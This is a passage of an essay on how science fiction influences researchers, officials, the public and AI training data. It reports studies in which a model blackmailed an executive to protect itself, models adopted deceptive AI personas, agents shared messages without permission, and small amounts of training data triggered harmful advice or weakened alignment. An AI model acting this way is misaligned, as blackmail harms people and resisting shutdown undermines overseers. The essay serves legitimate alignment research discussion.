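These sums assume that somebody examines the suggestion, which some audiences can do much better than others. Musa Giuliano (2020), in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes fiction's influence on researchers from its influence on the public and on policymakers, though he finds the boundaries blurry. He borrows Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander's comparison of inherited concepts to the pitons that earlier climbers left in a cliff. Marvin Minsky, for example,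 said that after reading Asimov's "Runaround" he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. Researchers should benefit most from fiction because they can test an inherited concept before relying on it, but they may all end up relying on the same concepts.

Officials have more power and less time, so they depend on other people to check claims. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of its blackmail test was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The test was partly a story, since the firm and the affair were invented, but it recorded what a real model did, which makes it much better evidence than *Mission: Impossible*. Still, an official who hears the 96% figure also needs to hear how few other options the model had. Otherwise the figure will mislead her as a film would, and she will have more reason to trust it because it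 came from a laboratory.

Most of the public can't check the suggestion. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives his impression that some of the least sensible people warning about AI in 2023 and 2024 used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He thinks this helped cause a backlash that left the issue polarised and gridlocked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that people who attack an argument for sounding like science fiction are only matching patterns, and that a future with powerful AI is bound to sound that way. He is right that the resemblance doesn't refute an argument, but it can still put people off, and Amodei was describing how people react.

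Defenders of science fiction usually cite its best stories, while critics cite typical ones. Musa Giuliano mentions the novelist Theodore Sturgeon's law, which holds that 90% of science fiction is crap because 90% of everything is. A researcher looking for ideas can discard nine stories in ten and lose only the time spent reading them, so the best ones matter to her. But a voter may see two films about AI in ten years. If Sturgeon is right and the voter picks films at random, there is an 81% chance that both are bad (0.9² = 0.81).

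Popularity doesn't guarantee accuracy, even though voters don't pick at random. As Musa Giuliano points out, a steel skeleton with a machine gun looks better on screen than tiny particles that copy themselves by consuming everything nearby, though the particles could do far more damage. A fair judgment of science fiction's usefulness to the public should therefore be based on what most people watch.

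### The stories that models learn from

Language models learn from stories, including stories about AI, whereas films like *Deep Impact* and *Contagion* don't change how asteroids or viruses behave. According to *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. A model first learns to predict text of all kinds, and its developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. If a situation resembles a story about a treacherous computer, the model may continue it the way such stories usually go.

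Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he describes it as still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

In May 2026 Anthropic blamed this mechanism for the blackmail in its tests, tracing the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), is more careful. They think safety training based mostly on ordinary chats left a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned earlier and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story. The model behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. They write that the model "most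 likely" got its expectations of AI from science fiction.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, adds that a scaled-down rerun of its safety training on a smaller model barely reduced the misbehaviour. That result supports the idea of a gap but doesn't identify what filled it. On 3 October 2026, the news site Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause rather than as the researchers' preferred hypothesis.

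Testing the idea properly requires changing a model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small language model from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with nearly everything about AI, including HAL, filtered out. For the other two, they added about 1% of synthetic documents to ordinary text. AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. Each version then chose between a safe and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

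| What the model read | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Existing writing about AI made this model worse, but adding more examples of AI behaving badly had only a small effect, which didn't spread to new scenarios. After further training as an assistant, the version trained on those extra examples even did better than the ordinary one. However, Tice and colleagues did get a lasting increase in misaligned choices when they added the bad examples late in training. Examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect.

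The models were far smaller than commercial ones, each version was trained only once, and picking one of two answers is much easier than carrying out a plan. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed news and research along with novels, and the added documents included mock research papers and lectures as well as science fiction. Research alone can have this effect. Transformer reports that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because it had read transcripts from Anthropic's published research.

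Stories don't need to be about AI to influence a model's behavior. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 short stories about people, including 100 in which a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In other experiments, models copied characters more when those characters resembled a helpful assistant. If that holds for real novels, the polite and competent HAL may be a worse influence than the Terminator. This is only a guess, because the stories in the experiments were artificial and had hardly any plot.

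Good examples can help commercial models too. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AI that didn't involve blackmail, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also included the AI's ethical reasoning reduced misconduct to about 3%. Novelists can easily supply such reasoning because they can report what a character thinks.

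This protection may be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, with up to 110 billion parameters. They trained one on documents about dispatching trading ships under a fair charter, then on examples where fairness and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 2% of the examples to favour profit, it did so only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter when asked. The same method also weakened the influence of documents that favoured profit, so developers may be able to override bad stories too. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods.

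A single writer can do very little about this. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, and the 1% they added was equivalent to about 42,000 novels. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* doubted that self-censorship by writers would make a difference. Developers choose the training text, so they can filter out bad examples, label them as bad or add good ones.

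A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article thought even filtering AI stories out of training data would fail, because a clever enough AI would seek power for its own reasons. Instrumental convergence, the tendency for many different goals to give an AI reason to seek power, doesn't depend on stories, so filtering can't be a complete solution. But a model can have more than one reason to misbehave, and removing one would still be useful.

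### Working rules

*A story can raise a possibility, but judging it requires evidence from outside the story.* A speaker who worries that rival AI systems might cooperate can mention *Colossus*, then turn to the OpenAI agents that shared messages without permission. Those agents all came from one company, so they are weak evidence about rivals, which leaves her with a smaller claim that she can defend.

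*Fiction is worth citing only if it is directly relevant, deserves the credit and won't bias the audience too much.* A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay suggested this while writing a paper on self-replicating machines that destroy civilisations. Fred Saberhagen had described such machines in his berserker stories, so the commenter credited him with the concept but didn't discuss the stories further, because they had little else to offer the paper. The citation meets the first two conditions, but the third is harder to meet. Some listeners at a talk on the subject hadn't taken it seriously, and the commenter thought that mentioning science fiction can make people treat a whole argument as science fiction. So the stories belong in the paper's references but probably not in the talk.

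One way to judge what a story adds to an argument is to remove it and see what is left. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for relying on parables and on the story of Sable. Without Sable, the book still has its theoretical arguments, which the critics call vague. Sable can't make up for vagueness in those arguments, but if they are clear, the parables don't weaken them.

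If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the model that threatened an executive may have learned from stories like HAL's, so its behaviour doesn't show that Clarke foresaw how machines would naturally act. The danger is still real, because a model can expose an affair whether or not it learned the threat from fiction.

One test of a story's usefulness is whether it prompts an official to ask a question that somebody can answer. *WarGames* passes easily. *The Terminator* fails if the official asks whether machines will rise against humanity, but it could pass if she asks who can switch off a particular system and what else would stop working if they did.
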